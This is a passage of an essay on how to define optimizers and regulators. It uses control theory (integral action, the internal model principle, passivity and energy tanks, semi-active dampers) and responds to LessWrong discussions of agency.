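Vanessa Kosoy made a more fundamental criticism in a review of Flint's essay for LessWrong's 2020 Review. She argued that Flint's optimizing systems are what mathematicians already call attractors, and that "despite perturbations" adds nothing to the definition because a system that remains in the basin will still reach the target. This is correct for a disturbance that moves the state and then stops, but not for disturbances that last, as the system x' = −x + xd showed.

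Kosoy mainly argued that agency is optimization plus learning. An agent can steer a class of possible worlds towards an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in. Kosoy wanted a concept that picks out the risks of AI, and argued that a concept without learning would also cover runaway global warming and, because bacteria spread, pandemics. Those dangers call for very different remedies.

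Success in many environments doesn't by itself require learning. A spring and damper bring a mass to rest at the same point whether it weighs a gram or a tonne. Learning becomes necessary when different environments call for opposite actions. Suppose that

x' = bu,

where u is the control and b is either 1 or −1, as if someone may have connected the motor backwards. The control u = −x makes the state decay if b = 1 and grow if b = −1. No other rule that depends only on the present x can do better in both cases, because from any positive x the control would have to be negative for one value of b and positive for the other. A controller with a memory can succeed by giving a brief push, observing which way x moves, and choosing the sign of its control accordingly.

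The marble can't do this, but neither can an ordinary thermostat. A thermostat connected to an air conditioner instead of a heater responds to a cold room by cooling it further, and keeps cooling it.

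## Does complete cancellation of a lasting disturbance require a regulator?

Some regulators that learn nothing return all the way to the target while a steady wind is still blowing, whereas the marble in the bowl comes to rest partway up the side.

When 300 kg of passengers get into a car whose steel springs have a combined stiffness of 120,000 newtons per metre, the body sinks by about 2.5 cm and stays there until they get out. In a car with self-levelling suspension, a valve linked to the axle lets in air until the body returns to its normal height, with the passengers still inside.

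Many regulators don't completely cancel a lasting disturbance, so failing to do so doesn't show that a system isn't a regulator. Under a constant force d, the motor-driven mass with PD control settles at d/k, just as the mass on a spring does. The heated room settles at 20 °C when it is 0 °C outside, but at only 18 °C when it is −10 °C outside. The open question is whether every system that completely cancels a lasting disturbance is a regulator.

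### Integral action

The valve works because the air it lets in accumulates. A controller can do the same by adding up the error over time. Let z be the accumulated displacement, and let a motor add the force −gz to the spring and damper, where g is the integral gain:

m x'' + c x' + kx + gz = d, with z' = x.

If d is constant, the mass can come to rest only at x = 0, because z keeps changing anywhere else. The motor's force gz then equals d. The loop is stable when ck > gm. With m = c = k = 1 and g = 0.2, a constant push of 1 first moves the mass out to 1.01, but the displacement shrinks to 0.13 after 10 time units and to 0.011 after 20.

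Pervozvanski and Freidovich (1997), in *Astatism in Nonlinear Control Systems with Application to Robotics*, call a system astatic if constant disturbances leave no lasting error. They note that a linear astatic system also keeps its error bounded when the disturbance grows forever at a limited rate. If the push on the mass grows by 0.1 per unit of time, the displacement settles at 0.5, whereas with only the spring and damper it would grow without limit.

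Pervozvanski and Freidovich extend the idea to robot arms, for which gravity is a lasting disturbance. In the earlier pendulum example, the motor exerts the torque −2(θ − θ*) − cθ'. If the target θ* is 1 radian from upright, gravity pulls the pendulum down to 1.50 radians, and adding an integral term brings it back to exactly 1. They prove that this works from any starting position if the proportional gain exceeds the steepest rate at which gravity's torque changes with angle, the integral term builds up slowly enough, and its maximum force is large enough to balance gravity and the disturbance together.

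### The internal model principle

The integrator cancels constant forces but not sinusoidal ones. Under a sinusoidal force with peak 1 and frequency ω = 1, the mass swings 1.00 either way with only the spring and damper, and 1.25 with the integrator added. The controller needs a different part to cancel this force.

Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved the internal model principle for linear systems in 1976. Under this principle, if a controller cancels a whole class of disturbances exactly, and still does so when the properties of the plant change slightly, it must contain something that can generate that class by itself.

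Suppose the mass is back at its target and stays there while the disturbance d(t) continues. The motor must still exert exactly −d(t), but the position sensor reads zero, so the controller has no input from which to compute this force and must produce it from its own dynamics. Without input, an integrator holds its last value, as needed to cancel a constant force, and an oscillator keeps swinging at its own frequency, as needed to cancel a sine wave of that frequency.

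The algebra is short. Engineers test linear systems with disturbances of the form e^(st), where s = 0 gives a constant and s = jω, with j the square root of −1, gives a sine wave. Once a stable system has settled into its response, every variable is a multiple of e^(st). Let P(s) be the displacement of the plant per unit of force and C(s) the controller's opposing force per unit of displacement. Then x = P(s)(d − C(s)x), and so

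x = P(s) d / (1 + P(s)C(s)).

*The Internal Model Principle* (2018), a Purdue University course handout, starts from a formula of this type for the error in following a reference signal. If P(s) is neither zero nor infinite, the displacement vanishes only if C(s) is infinite, which means the controller can produce an output of that shape with no input. The integrator has C(s) = g/s, which is infinite at s = 0. This doesn't depend on P, so the displacement still vanishes if the mass or friction changes, as long as the loop stays stable.

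A controller that doesn't have to be robust doesn't need such a part. An engineer who knows that the push is 1 and the stiffness is 1 can move the set point to −1, and the mass will settle at exactly 0. But if the stiffness is really 1.05, the mass settles at −0.048, and if the push rises to 2, it settles at 1. A high gain is another option, but it reduces the error without eliminating it.

Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, proves a version of the principle for any system, linear or not, that has finitely many states and moves in discrete steps. The proof assumes that the error eventually stays at zero and that the controller receives only the error, so once the error stays at zero, the controller's next state depends only on its present state. It also assumes that any two different states of the outside world eventually lead to different states of the controller.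 If two states of the world corresponded to the same controller state, the controller would behave identically in both cases from then on, which contradicts the last assumption. Each state of the world therefore has its own controller state, and the controller's sequence of states copies the world's.

Once feedback has brought the error to zero, it has nothing left to act on, and the controller runs by itself. *The Internal Model Principle*, an explanatory essay on the Alignment Forum, notes that such a controller seems at first to be the opposite of feedback. The theory is less complete for nonlinear systems with continuous motion. *About Robustness of Control Systems Embedding an Internal Model* (Bin, Astolfi and Marconi, 2020) describes an internal model as necessary and sufficient in the linear case, and takes up the extension to general nonlinear systems.

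### Passive devices that cancel completely

Nothing in the principle requires the generating part to have a sensor or a power supply. Consider the ordinary spring and damper again, but look at velocity instead of position:

m v' + cv + k∫v dt = d.

The spring's force is k times the accumulated velocity, so the spring is an integrator. Under any constant force, the velocity goes to exactly zero, whatever the values of m, c and k. The spring therefore cancels a lasting disturbance completely and robustly. We tend not to notice this because we usually care about the mass's position, not its velocity.

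A tuned vibration absorber can hold the main mass still against a sine-wave push at one frequency. The absorber is a second mass mₐ, attached to the main mass by an undamped spring of stiffness kₐ. When the push has frequency √(kₐ/mₐ), the absorber's swings build up until its spring exerts exactly the opposite force on the main mass. If m = c = k = 1 and mₐ = kₐ = 0.5, a push of peak 1 at ω = 1 leaves the main mass motionless while the absorber swings by 2 in each direction.

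The absorber cancels the push whatever its strength and timing, even if m, c or k changes, but the cancellation depends on the frequency. At ω = 1.1 the main mass still swings by 0.35, compared with 0.89 without the absorber. An electronic oscillator in a controller has to match the frequency too, so the absorber is an internal model in the same sense.

Dry friction can cancel even a varying push. A heavy box on a rough floor stays still however the push varies, as long as it doesn't exceed some threshold. Friction never delivers energy, so the box is passive. But like the puck on a flat floor, it has no target to return to.

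A passive object can return to a target position and hold it exactly against a lasting force, with nothing that senses or regulates. One example is a ball in a V-shaped groove with viscous friction, where the target is the bottom. The groove's straight sides push the ball towards the bottom with the same force U at every distance. A ball at rest at the bottom stays there under any push weaker than U, because the push can't move it up either side. If the ball starts elsewhere and such a push is constant, the ball rolls back and settles exactly at the bottom.

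The groove also has no part that generates the disturbance in advance. At the bottom, the force from the sides can take any value between −U and U, so it balances any push in that range. This is possible only because the force jumps at x = 0, so the linear principle doesn't cover it. Sliding mode controllers use a similar jump. A motor switches rapidly between full force in one direction and full force in the other, and the average force cancels the disturbance.

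One might reply that a spring or an absorber doesn't model anything, and that the principle should be about real models. The essay *Seven ways to improve the Internal Model Principle* concludes that the principle, in its present form, can't show that an optimizer must contain a model of the world. It retells an example from Thobani's *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* (2024). High and low waves alternate hourly on a beach. The first wave throws a radioactive rock up the beach for good if it is high, or drags it down to the seabed for good if it is low. One can work out which kind of wave is arriving now from the rock's position and whether its radioactive decay shows an even or odd number of hours. The rock therefore satisfies the conditions of the abstract theorem, although it controls nothing.

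The essay suggests requiring that changes in the world cause changes in the model, and that the controller act on the world. Those requirements exclude the rock but not the spring, because a stronger push stretches the spring further and the spring's tension stops the mass. Thobani's own, stricter requirement is that a model make predictions that represent something in the world and that an agent can use to guide its actions. A spring presumably fails this, but so does a plain integrator, which only adds up errors. Under that requirement, complete cancellation no longer implies a model, even in a motor-driven regulator.

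Complete cancellation also works only for disturbances whose future follows from their past. An integrator or oscillator can reproduce these but not random ones, so gusts of wind still disturb a car with self-levelling suspension.

### What linear passive systems cannot do

The original idea still holds in part, because no linear passive system cancels the effect of a constant force on position. But a spring cancels the effect of a constant force on velocity, and an absorber cancels the effect of a sine-wave force on position.

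The proof uses the ratio of velocity to force at the disturbance port, called the mechanical admittance, Y(s). Its inverse is the mechanical impedance, Z(s). If we push with a sine wave, the real part of Y gives the component of the velocity in step with the force, and so determines the average power that flows in. The same holds for oscillating pushes that grow over time, for which s has a positive real part. Such a push can start from almost nothing with the system at rest, when there is no stored energy to extract, so the real part of Y must be non-negative for a passive system at every such s. Functions with this property are called positive real. As Hogan and Buerger (2005) point out in *Impedance and Interaction Control*, the inverse of a positive-real function is also positive real, so Z is as well.

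Since velocity is s times displacement, the displacement per unit of force is Y(s)/s. For this to vanish under a constant force, Y must go to zero faster than s as s approaches 0, so near 0 it must behave like a·sⁿ, where a is a constant and n is at least 2.

As s turns 90 degrees from the positive real axis to the imaginary axis, the angle of sⁿ turns n times as far, which is at least 180 degrees when n is 2 or more. Somewhere on the way the real part of asⁿ must be negative, whatever the sign of a, so the system isn't passive. With n = 1 the angle turns only 90 degrees, which is compatible with passivity. An ordinary spring is an example, with Y close to s/k and a displacement of d/k.

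The only other way for a linear passive system to have no static deflection is for Y to be zero everywhere, which means the point is rigid. The box and the groove are nonlinear versions of this exception, because below the threshold they don't move at all. In real materials, though, the rough spots where a box touches the floor bend slightly before they slip, and steel gives a little at the bottom of a groove. For small enough pushes, these contacts behave like very stiff springs and deflect very slightly.

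The absorber can cancel the displacement completely because the disturbance's frequency isn't zero. For a sine wave, displacement is velocity divided by jω, so the displacement vanishes whenever the velocity does. Y therefore needs only a simple zero at jω, and a positive-real function can have simple zeros anywhere on the imaginary axis. At s = 0, dividing by s cancels one zero, so Y would need a double zero there, which a positive-real function cannot have.

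### A mass that moves against the hand

A linear system that cancels constant forces in position is therefore active at the disturbance port. The integrator example shows how energy leaves through that port. When a push d changes slowly, the integrator's force gz stays close to d. Since the displacement x is the rate of change of z, it is about d'/g, and the velocity is about d''/g. For a sine-wave push, d'' equals −ω²d, so the velocity is opposite to the push at nearly every moment, and the mass does work on the hand that pushes it.

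The impedance of the whole system is

Z(s) = ms + c + k/s + g/s²,

and at s = jω its real part is c − g/ω². With c = 1 and g = 0.2, this is negative for every frequency below √0.2, or about 0.45. Suppose that a hand pushes with a peak force of 1 at ω = 0.2, which takes about 31 units of time per cycle. The hand gains 1.61 units of energy in every cycle, for as long as it continues, and the motor's supply provides them. With the integrator switched off, the hand would lose 0.65 per cycle to the damper.

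*Positive Damping Region* (Peng, Ru and colleagues, 2026) calls a non-negative real part the positive damping condition and checks it one frequency at a time, because many useful devices, such as power inverters, satisfy it only in certain bands. The method also measures how much extra damping a system would need, which for the integrator depends on the frequency. An extra damper of strength 4 lowers the frequency above which the condition holds from 0.45 to 0.2. But the damping needed to offset the integrator, g/ω², grows without bound as ω approaches zero, so no damper makes the system passive at all frequencies.

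### Coupling to passive objects

An observer can detect this activity without measuring energy, by attaching objects to the mass. A heavy enough object triggers the instability in Hogan's example of integral action. Under his stability condition, ck must be greater than gM, where M is the total mass including the object, so with the numbers above M must be less than 5.

The two limits are connected because a mass of 5 on a spring of stiffness 1 swings at a frequency of √(1/5), about 0.45, which is exactly the frequency below which the integrator supplies energy instead of absorbing it. A heavier mass swings more slowly, so it gains energy in every cycle. When M = 10, each full swing is about twice as large as the last.

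Hogan and Buerger observe that most robots are much heavier than anything they carry, which hides the problem. It could matter in space or underwater, where a robot can handle very massive objects because it doesn't have to support their weight.

Colgate and Hogan (1988), in *Robust control of dynamically interacting systems*, generalized such examples into a theorem for linear systems with one port. Such a system is guaranteed to remain stable when coupled to any passive object only if it is passive itself. Hogan and Buerger outline the proof. In a passive system, force and velocity are never more than a quarter of a cycle out of step. When two passive systems are coupled, their shifts add up to at most half a cycle, which isn't enough for a swing to reinforce itself. In a system that isn't passive, the shift exceeds a quarter of a cycle at some frequency. Coupling it to a pure mass or a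 pure spring adds another quarter, and a suitably sized mass or spring makes the swings grow.

It is therefore enough to test with masses and springs: if none of them destabilizes the system, it is passive. With the integrator, only masses can destabilize the loop, since an added spring raises k and makes the loop more stable. Hogan and Buerger describe the opposite case, a robot with a flexible structure and feedback from a force sensor. It remained stable with masses of up to 10 kg attached but became unstable against a spring of stiffness 100.

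Khong and van der Schaft (2017), in *Converse passivity theorems*, prove similar results for nonlinear systems. In the version closest to robotics, an outside force acts on a system coupled to an unknown passive partner. The system is output strictly passive, as the spring and damper is, if and only if the square of its output, added up over time, stays within a fixed multiple of the same sum for the force, whatever the passive partner. They add that a robot's surroundings are usually unknown but that it is not unreasonable to assume they are passive, which is why many engineers want robots to be passive too.

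At least in the linear case, a controller that holds a position exactly against every constant force therefore can't also be safe to attach to every passive object.

### How much depends on exactness?

Only complete cancellation rules out passivity. If the integrator leaks, so that z' = x − λz and old errors gradually fade, the real part of the impedance becomes c − g/(ω² + λ²), which is never negative if λ² is at least g/c. The system is then passive, but a constant push d leaves a deflection of d/(k + g/λ).

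| Added to the mass, spring and damper (m = c = k = 1) | Displacement under a constant push of 1 | Hand's gain per cycle at ω = 0.2 | Limit on total mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | −0.65 | None |
| Integrator, g = 0.2 | 0 | 1.61 | 5 |
| Integrator and extra damper of strength 4 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Integrator with slow leak, λ = 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.85 | 5.8 |
| Integrator with fast leak, λ = 0.5 | 0.71 | −0.11 | None |

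With the slow leak, the system no longer cancels a constant force completely, but it is still active. A remaining error therefore doesn't prove that a linear system is passive, although exact cancellation of a constant force does prove that it is active.

A very small error doesn't prove that there is a regulator either. With g = 10,000 and λ = 100, the leaky system is passive, and a push of 1 moves it by only 0.01, the same distance it would move a plain spring of stiffness 101. Someone who measures only the resting position, with a ruler too coarse to detect 0.01, can't distinguish the leaky system or the spring from the integrator, which cancels the push completely. Pushing slowly and measuring the energy, or attaching a heavy enough mass, would distinguish the integrator from the other two.

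## Must an optimizer spend energy of its own against disturbances?

The integral controller, which returns a mass exactly to its target under a constant push, also gives energy to a hand that pushes slowly enough. A spring can't keep giving energy for long. A marble in a bowl returns using energy it had at the start or got from the push, whereas a person who rolls the marble back uses energy from food. Perhaps, then, an optimizer is a system that uses its own energy to resist disturbances.

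### The case for energy

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) classified behaviour by what an observer can tell from outside, dividing it first by the source of its energy. Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy of its output. The object may have stored that energy earlier, but the input that triggers the reaction doesn't power it directly. Behaviour is passive if all the energy comes from the immediate input, as with a thrown stone, or if the object only controls energy that stays outside it, as a soaring bird does.

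In this scheme, purposeful behaviour is a kind of active behaviour, so energy is necessary for purpose but not sufficient. A clock has its own energy, yet its movement doesn't lead to any particular final state. Purposeful behaviour also needs signals from the goal at some stage, as when a torpedo seeks its target.

The marble seems to belong in the same category as the thrown stone, but at the top of its swing it has stored the energy of the push as height. The definition doesn't settle whether the push then powers the return "directly", so we need a more exact one.

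Powers (1994) gives a better argument for the importance of energy in *Perceptual Control Theory at 40*, which explains behaviour as the control of what an organism perceives. In an ordinary physical link, if A pushes on B, B pushes back on A just as hard. In sensing, however, metabolism keeps a nerve ending on the brink of firing, so a tiny stimulus releases a signal with many times the energy of the stimulus, and muscles amplify the signal much further. An organism can therefore respond to something with a large force without noticeably affecting it.

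Powers illustrates this with a fat child and a thin child on a seesaw. The fat child's end rests on the ground. A helper puts a hand on the thin child's end and pushes, harder when the fat child is low and less hard when the fat child is high, until the board is level. The only link from the board to the helper is a little reflected light, which supplies almost no energy. The energy for the push comes from the helper's last few meals. (Powers adds that the helper could also choose another angle, a matter for a later section.)

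A cable and a weight can bring the seesaw back to level after a push, without the helper. Powers imagines a cable that drags a weight towards the thin child's end whenever the fat child's end sinks, but overstates the case in arguing that all such devices fail because nobody can get more out of a physical system than went into it. Suppose the children weigh 40 kg and 25 kg and each sits 2 metres from the pivot. A 30 kg weight placed 1 metre out on the thin child's side balances them. Let the cable move this weight outwards by 1.75 cm for every degree that the fat child's end sinks, and back again as it rises. Pushing that end half a metre below level now takes about 19 joules, because the weight has to slide uphill. When the push stops, the device in effect acts as a spring, returning the board with the same 19 joules, and with some friction the board comes to rest level.

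Unlike this device, the helper can adjust to a different child and keep supplying energy. If a 28 kg child replaces the thin one, the helper pushes less hard, while the device settles nearly 6 degrees off level. If one 40 kg child after another gets on at the ground and gets off half a metre higher, each needs 196 joules, and a device without a supply soon runs out of energy.

Deacon and García-Valdecasas (2023) argue in *A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality* that things fall, cool and dissolve without any work to pull them towards these end states, whereas goal-directed activity involves work that changes what would otherwise have happened. That work can also speed up a natural trend, as when someone stirs coffee to dissolve the sugar faster. The marble's return to the bottom would count as something that happens by itself, and the helper's push as an intervention.

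### Available storage

Willems's theory of dissipative systems provides a way to make "energy of its own" exact. The available storage of a state is the most energy that anyone could extract from the system if it starts in that state. As Hughes and Branford (2021), in *Dissipativity, reciprocity and passive network synthesis*, set it out, with s as the supply rate,

Sₐ(x₀) = sup ( −∫₀ᵀ s dt ),

where the supremum (the least upper bound) covers every possible input and every duration T. Willems proved that the available storage is finite for every starting state if and only if the system is dissipative. At a port where s is force times velocity, a system is therefore active exactly when there is some state from which one can draw unlimited energy.

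Even with friction, the available storage equals all of the stored energy. Suppose you hold a ball still at x = 1 against a spring with k = c = 1, so that the spring stores ½. If you let the ball back to the target at x = 0 at a steady speed over 100 units of time, friction dissipates only 0.01 and you gain 0.49. By going more slowly, you can get as close to ½ as you like. At the target the stored energy is zero, so the available storage is zero too.

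For a linear system at rest at its target, the available storage is either zero or infinite. If a push extracts any energy, a push of the same shape and twice the strength extracts four times as much, and the strength can increase without limit. The available storage is zero for the spring and infinite for the integral controller, which is consistent with the energy criterion.

But the motor with PD control, which imitates a spring and damper, also scores zero. The 1943 definition would presumably call it active, since its motor runs on a battery. Suppose a hand pushes the mass with a constant force of 1 until it settles, then lets go, and the mass returns to its target. With m = c = k = 1, the hand does 1 unit of work. The mass begins and ends at rest in the same place on a smooth floor, so the motor must have absorbed that whole unit on balance. A perfect motor could use it to charge the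 battery. Real motors drain their batteries because current heats the windings and the electronics need power, but none of that energy has to go into opposing the push.

### Systems that spend energy without an aim

A system can use its own energy to recover from disturbances without having an aim. In a pendulum clock, a falling weight gives the pendulum a small push on each swing. Suppose that friction removes a tenth of the pendulum's energy per swing and the push adds a fixed amount e. The energy settles at 10e. If a draught takes away half the pendulum's energy, the pushes restore nine-tenths of the loss within 22 swings. The clock returns to its usual swing using its own energy, although nothing in it measures the swing.

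Some physical patterns also draw on a supply of energy and recover from disturbances, but it would be odd to say that they aim at anything. A candle flame's heat melts and vaporizes the wax that fuels it, and the flame regains its shape after a light breath of air. When a pan of oil heated from below forms convection cells, in which warm oil rises and cooler oil sinks, the cells reappear after someone stirs the oil. A tropical storm draws heat from the sea and can survive crossing a small island. Physicists call such patterns dissipative structures (a different sense of "dissipative" from Willems's) because they last only while energy flows through them and turns into waste heat.

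One reply is that structures such as flames and convection cells are too fragile to count as optimizers. Heylighen, Beigi and Busseniers (2022), in *The role of self-maintaining resilient reaction networks …*, say that these structures maintain themselves but withstand far fewer kinds of disturbance than living systems do. The paper names several general mechanisms that increase resilience, including negative feedback, reserves of resources, and more than one way to make the same product. But a flame and a bacterium both use energy, so these mechanisms, not energy use, would distinguish them.

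Deacon and García-Valdecasas also require more than energy use. On their account, a single self-organizing process still heads for a terminal state that depends on outside conditions and that the process itself tends to undermine. They propose linking two such processes so that one's waste product is an ingredient of the other, and each keeps the other from running to completion. The pair then develops towards a state that sustains both. Whether or not this account of living things is right, its requirement concerns how the processes are organized, so a candle could use just as much energy without meeting it.

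We could instead require a system to spend more energy when something disturbs it. This would exclude the clock, whose weight gives the same push whatever happens, but not a small electric motor connected to a 12-volt battery. As the motor turns, its windings generate a voltage that opposes the battery's. A load slows the motor and reduces this opposing voltage, so more current flows and the motor produces more torque.

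A motor can spend energy of its own against a disturbance, and spend more when the disturbance is larger, yet still merely settle. For example, a motor with a resistance of 1 ohm that generates 0.05 volts for each radian per second turns at 240 radians per second without a load. A load of 0.05 newton-metres slows it to 220 and draws 12 watts from the battery, and twice the load slows it to 200 and draws 24 watts. When the load is removed, the speed returns to 240. The motor's speed obeys the same kind of equation as the marble in honey, except that its resting value isn't zero, so the motor settles at its speed much as the marble settles at the bottom.

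### A damper that selects its force

We can test whether an energy supply is necessary by looking at a regulator that can only remove energy, such as the semi-active dampers car makers sell. *Vibration Control Using Semi-Active Force Generators* (Karnopp, Crosby and Harwood, 1974) described a device of this kind that responds to feedback signals but doesn't need the power supply of a conventional servomechanism. In the paper's computer simulations, it performed about as well as fully active vibration control.

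A common example is a shock absorber with an adjustable valve. Opening the valve makes the shock absorber softer, and closing it makes it harder. Its force always opposes the motion between the car's body and the wheel, so it removes energy at every setting. The controller needs a little power to move the valve, but none of that power reaches the car's body or the wheel.

An ordinary damper is a compromise, because a soft one lets the body bounce at its natural frequency and a hard one passes quick bumps on to the body. Karnopp's "sky-hook" is an imaginary damper that connects the body to a fixed point in the sky, so it resists the body's motion but not the wheel's. The effect is easy to calculate for a unit mass on a unit spring above a road that rises and falls as a sine wave, with the body's movement expressed as a multiple of the road's.

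| Damper | Bumps at the natural frequency | Bumps at three times that frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, c = 0.2 | 5.10 | 0.15 |
| Hard, c = 1.4 | 1.23 | 0.48 |
| Sky-hook, c = 1.4 | 0.71 | 0.11 |

A real damper can't be attached to the sky, so a device between the body and the wheel has to imitate the sky-hook. Suppose the body is rising at 0.2 metres per second and the sky-hook would pull it down with a force of 1,000 newtons. If the wheel is falling at 0.1 metres per second, the two are moving apart, and a damper between them can supply this pull. If the wheel is rising at 0.5 metres per second, the gap is closing at 0.3 metres per second. The device would then have to supply 300 watts to pull the body down, but a damper can only dissipate energy, and it pushes the body up instead. The controller can only limit this push by making the damper as soft as possible. Valášek and Kortüm (2002),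 in *Semi-Active Suspension Systems II*, use the term clipping for computing the ideal force and then setting the damper to the nearest force it can produce.

Some recent dampers use a magnetorheological fluid, which thickens in a magnetic field. *VISKY* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) simulates one whose damping coefficient ranges from 2,100 to 19,600 newton-seconds per metre as the command voltage goes from 0 to 5 volts. At a closing speed of 0.3 metres per second, the viscous part of its force would push the body up with 630 newtons at the softest setting and 5,880 at the hardest. The control law adds acceleration feedback and accounts for the wheel. On a simulated bump, it reduced the body's typical (root-mean-square) acceleration by 47.6% compared with passive damping.

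The damper protects the passenger by choosing when to take energy out. Its sensors and valve use power, but that power does no work against the bumps. If a defender of the energy criterion counts it anyway, then what matters is that the system senses and selects, since using power would not distinguish the damper from a radio. The 1943 classification would group the damper with the soaring bird, which controls energy that remains outside it. Both are then passive and so, by definition, without a purpose, which is a strange result because the bird seeks out rising air.

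ISS doesn't distinguish a good choice from a bad one either. Let a controller vary the damping c(t) of a mass on a spring in any way it likes between two positive limits, c₁ and c₂, with a disturbance d acting on the mass. Take the function W = E + εmxv, where E is the energy and ε is small. Then

W' = −(c − εm)v² − εcxv − εkx² + (v + εx)d.

The cross term εcxv is at most ½εkx² + εc₂²v²/(2k) in size. If ε is small enough, the other losses outweigh it however c varies, and the rest of the proof for the ball still holds. The mass is therefore ISS whether the controller follows the sky-hook rule, follows the opposite rule, or chooses the valve setting at random.

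Some targets need a continual supply of energy. Borja and Ortega describe a "dissipation obstacle" in circuits where a capacitor is connected in parallel with a resistor. To hold 10 volts across a 5-ohm resistor, something must supply 20 watts for as long as the voltage lasts. Similarly, a room held at 20 °C in freezing weather loses heat all the time. The obstacle doesn't arise when the target is the position of a mechanical system, since friction takes no energy from a mass that isn't moving. Even where a target needs energy, the supply doesn't have to be regulated. A heater left on at a fixed setting also keeps a room above the outdoor temperature.

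### Inside or outside the battery?

Even for the integral controller, the label "active" depends on an assumption about the energy supply. The calculation that gave it infinite available storage assumed that its motor never runs out of energy. Suppose instead that the motor runs on a battery holding 1,000 units of energy, and a hand pushes with a peak force of 1 at the frequency ω = 0.2, as in the earlier example. In each cycle the integrator puts out 2.01 units, of which the damper dissipates 0.40 and the hand absorbs 1.61. With a lossless motor, the battery lasts just under 500 cycles.

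If we count the battery as part of the system, its charge is part of the state. No one can extract more than 1,000 units plus the mechanical energy the mass started with, so the available storage is finite and the robot is passive. If we leave the battery out, the same robot is active. Whether Powers's helper or a candle is passive also depends on what we include in the system. The helper, for example, is passive if we include the sandwiches.

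Even when the robot is plugged into the mains, it is passive if we count the mains lead as a second port, because the energy that leaves through the hand's port can't exceed what enters through both ports plus what the robot had stored. Conservation of energy makes every physical system passive if we count all its stores and ports. We call a system active when energy can come out at one port from a source that we have chosen not to count.

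### Energy tanks

Roboticists use this freedom in a method called the energy tank. Because of Colgate and Hogan's theorem about coupling, many engineers treat passivity at the point of contact as a firm requirement. Califano, Rashad and colleagues (2022) call this "passivity as must" in *On the use of energy tanks for robotic systems*. Useful control laws often violate the requirement, and adding an energy tank makes them meet it.

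The tank is a number in the controller, xₜ, which represents a stored energy T = ½xₜ². Suppose the control law asks for a force w while the robot moves with velocity v. The motor exerts w, and the controller updates the number by

xₜ' = −wv/xₜ.

It follows that T' = −wv, so the tank loses the energy that the motor delivers and gains the energy that the motor absorbs. The sum of the robot's mechanical energy and T then rises no faster than the surroundings supply energy, so the robot is passive with this sum as its storage function. The force w can follow any rule, except that the controller switches it off when T is below a small threshold and isn't rising.

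In an example from Califano and colleagues, a constant force of 1 accelerates a unit mass from rest. If the tank starts with 1 unit of energy, it contains 1 − ½t² at time t and is empty after 1.41 units of time, when the mass has all of the energy. Some engineers had hoped to avoid the cut-off by setting T = e^(xₜ), which is never zero. But the tank still runs out of energy, and xₜ goes to minus infinity at the moment it does, because the formula for T changes only how the controller represents that energy.

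A tank can even make the integral controller passive. With m = c = k = 1 and g = 0.2, the integrator uses 0.625 units of energy to cancel a new constant push of 1, and the damper turns all of it into heat. Keeping the mass at its target afterwards takes no mechanical energy. When the push stops, the integrator uses another 0.625 units to bring the mass back. A tank of 10 units therefore holds enough energy for about 16 such changes in the push, and until it runs out, the system cancels each constant push completely. Once the tank is empty, the mass stays displaced under a new push, because only the hand can supply the energy that the damper removes. The earlier proof that complete cancellation requires an active system doesn't apply here, because it covers linear systems and a controller that switches itself off is nonlinear.

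*Energy Tank-Based Policies for Robust Aerial Physical Interaction with Moving Objects* (2022) states that a flying robot stays passive whatever its controller does, as long as its energy tank isn't fully drained. The tank also collects some of the energy that the controller's damping removes, so the robot can reuse it. Passivity in this sense therefore constrains the robot's behavior very little before the tank runs out.

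Califano and colleagues, who helped develop the energy-tank method, point out that passivity does not make a robot safe, because a full tank may empty all at once. A hundred joules, for instance, would send a 1 kg tool off at 14 metres per second. *Learning passive policies with virtual energy tanks in robotics* similarly warns that with a naive tank design, robust stability has no connection to any safety guarantee. Some engineers add a safety rule that destroys passivity, then add a tank to restore it. Califano and colleagues ask why an action that is already safe should need a tank.

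Someone also has to decide how much energy to put in the tank and when to refill it. Walking, for example, needs a continual supply of energy. A supervising program can refill the tank, but Califano and colleagues concede that the robot is then no longer passive if the program counts as part of it. They suggest using tanks to monitor where energy goes, rather than relying on them blindly to recover passivity.

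### One port and one time span

We can try to repair the criterion by fixing these choices in advance. We start the system at its target with its battery or tank full, let a hand push at the disturbance port for a set time, and count only the energy that crosses that port. We call the system active if the hand can get more energy out than it puts in. This is impossible with a spring that starts at its target, but possible with the robot with the integral controller, whether we draw the boundary inside or outside the battery.

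The time span has to suit the system. If the integral controller starts from rest, its energy balance implies that the hand gains nothing from a push lasting three units of time or less, however strong, because the integral term needs time to build up. Over the 31 units of one slow cycle, the hand can gain. Over a very long span, the battery goes flat. An unlimited span would remove the need to choose, but no experiment could use it. *Dissipativity and stability of interconnections* (Willems and Takaba, 2006) lets the bound on a dissipative system's outflow differ from one trajectory to another. A record of finite length can't rule out such a bound, since the system may have started with a larger store. Anyone testing for activity in a laboratory must therefore choose a port and a duration first.

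With both fixed, the criterion gives definite answers. They don't match the distinction between regulators and systems that merely settle.

| System, starting at its target | Contains a regulator? | Can the hand gain energy at the port? |
|---|---|---|
| Mass on a spring with a damper | No | No |
| Mass held by a motor with PD control | Yes | No |
| Mass on a spring with a sensor-controlled damper | Yes | No |
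| Electric motor running on a battery | No | Yes |
| Mass held by a motor with integral control | Yes | Yes |

A steam engine shows that delivering energy is different from correcting for disturbances. The engine delivers energy to whatever turns with its shaft whether or not its governor is connected. That energy comes from the boiler in both cases. The governor only opens and closes the steam valve, which takes a very small share of the engine's power.

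*A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, an early summary of cybernetics, concluded that "considerations of energy were immaterial" and that what travelled round the circuit was information. This describes the governor's contribution, which is to make the steam supply depend on the engine's speed, but it goes too far as a description of the engine, which stops when the boiler cools.

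## How have experiments told active correction from passive stiffness?

An engineer can find out what a steam engine's governor contributes by disconnecting it and putting a load on the engine. Whatever keeps a person upright or holds body weight steady is harder to disconnect, so researchers have looked for active correction by working out what the passive parts would do by themselves and comparing this with what actually happens.

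### The test for a controlled variable

Powers, who used the seesaw to argue for the importance of energy, also devised a general test for control, and the psychologist Richard Marken developed it further. As Marken explains in *The Study of Living Control Systems*, a system controls a variable if it acts to keep the variable at a reference value despite disturbances. When the reference value is zero, a good control system obeys

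output ≈ −d/F,

where d is the amount by which the disturbance would change the variable and F is the change that one unit of output produces. The output therefore mirrors the disturbance.

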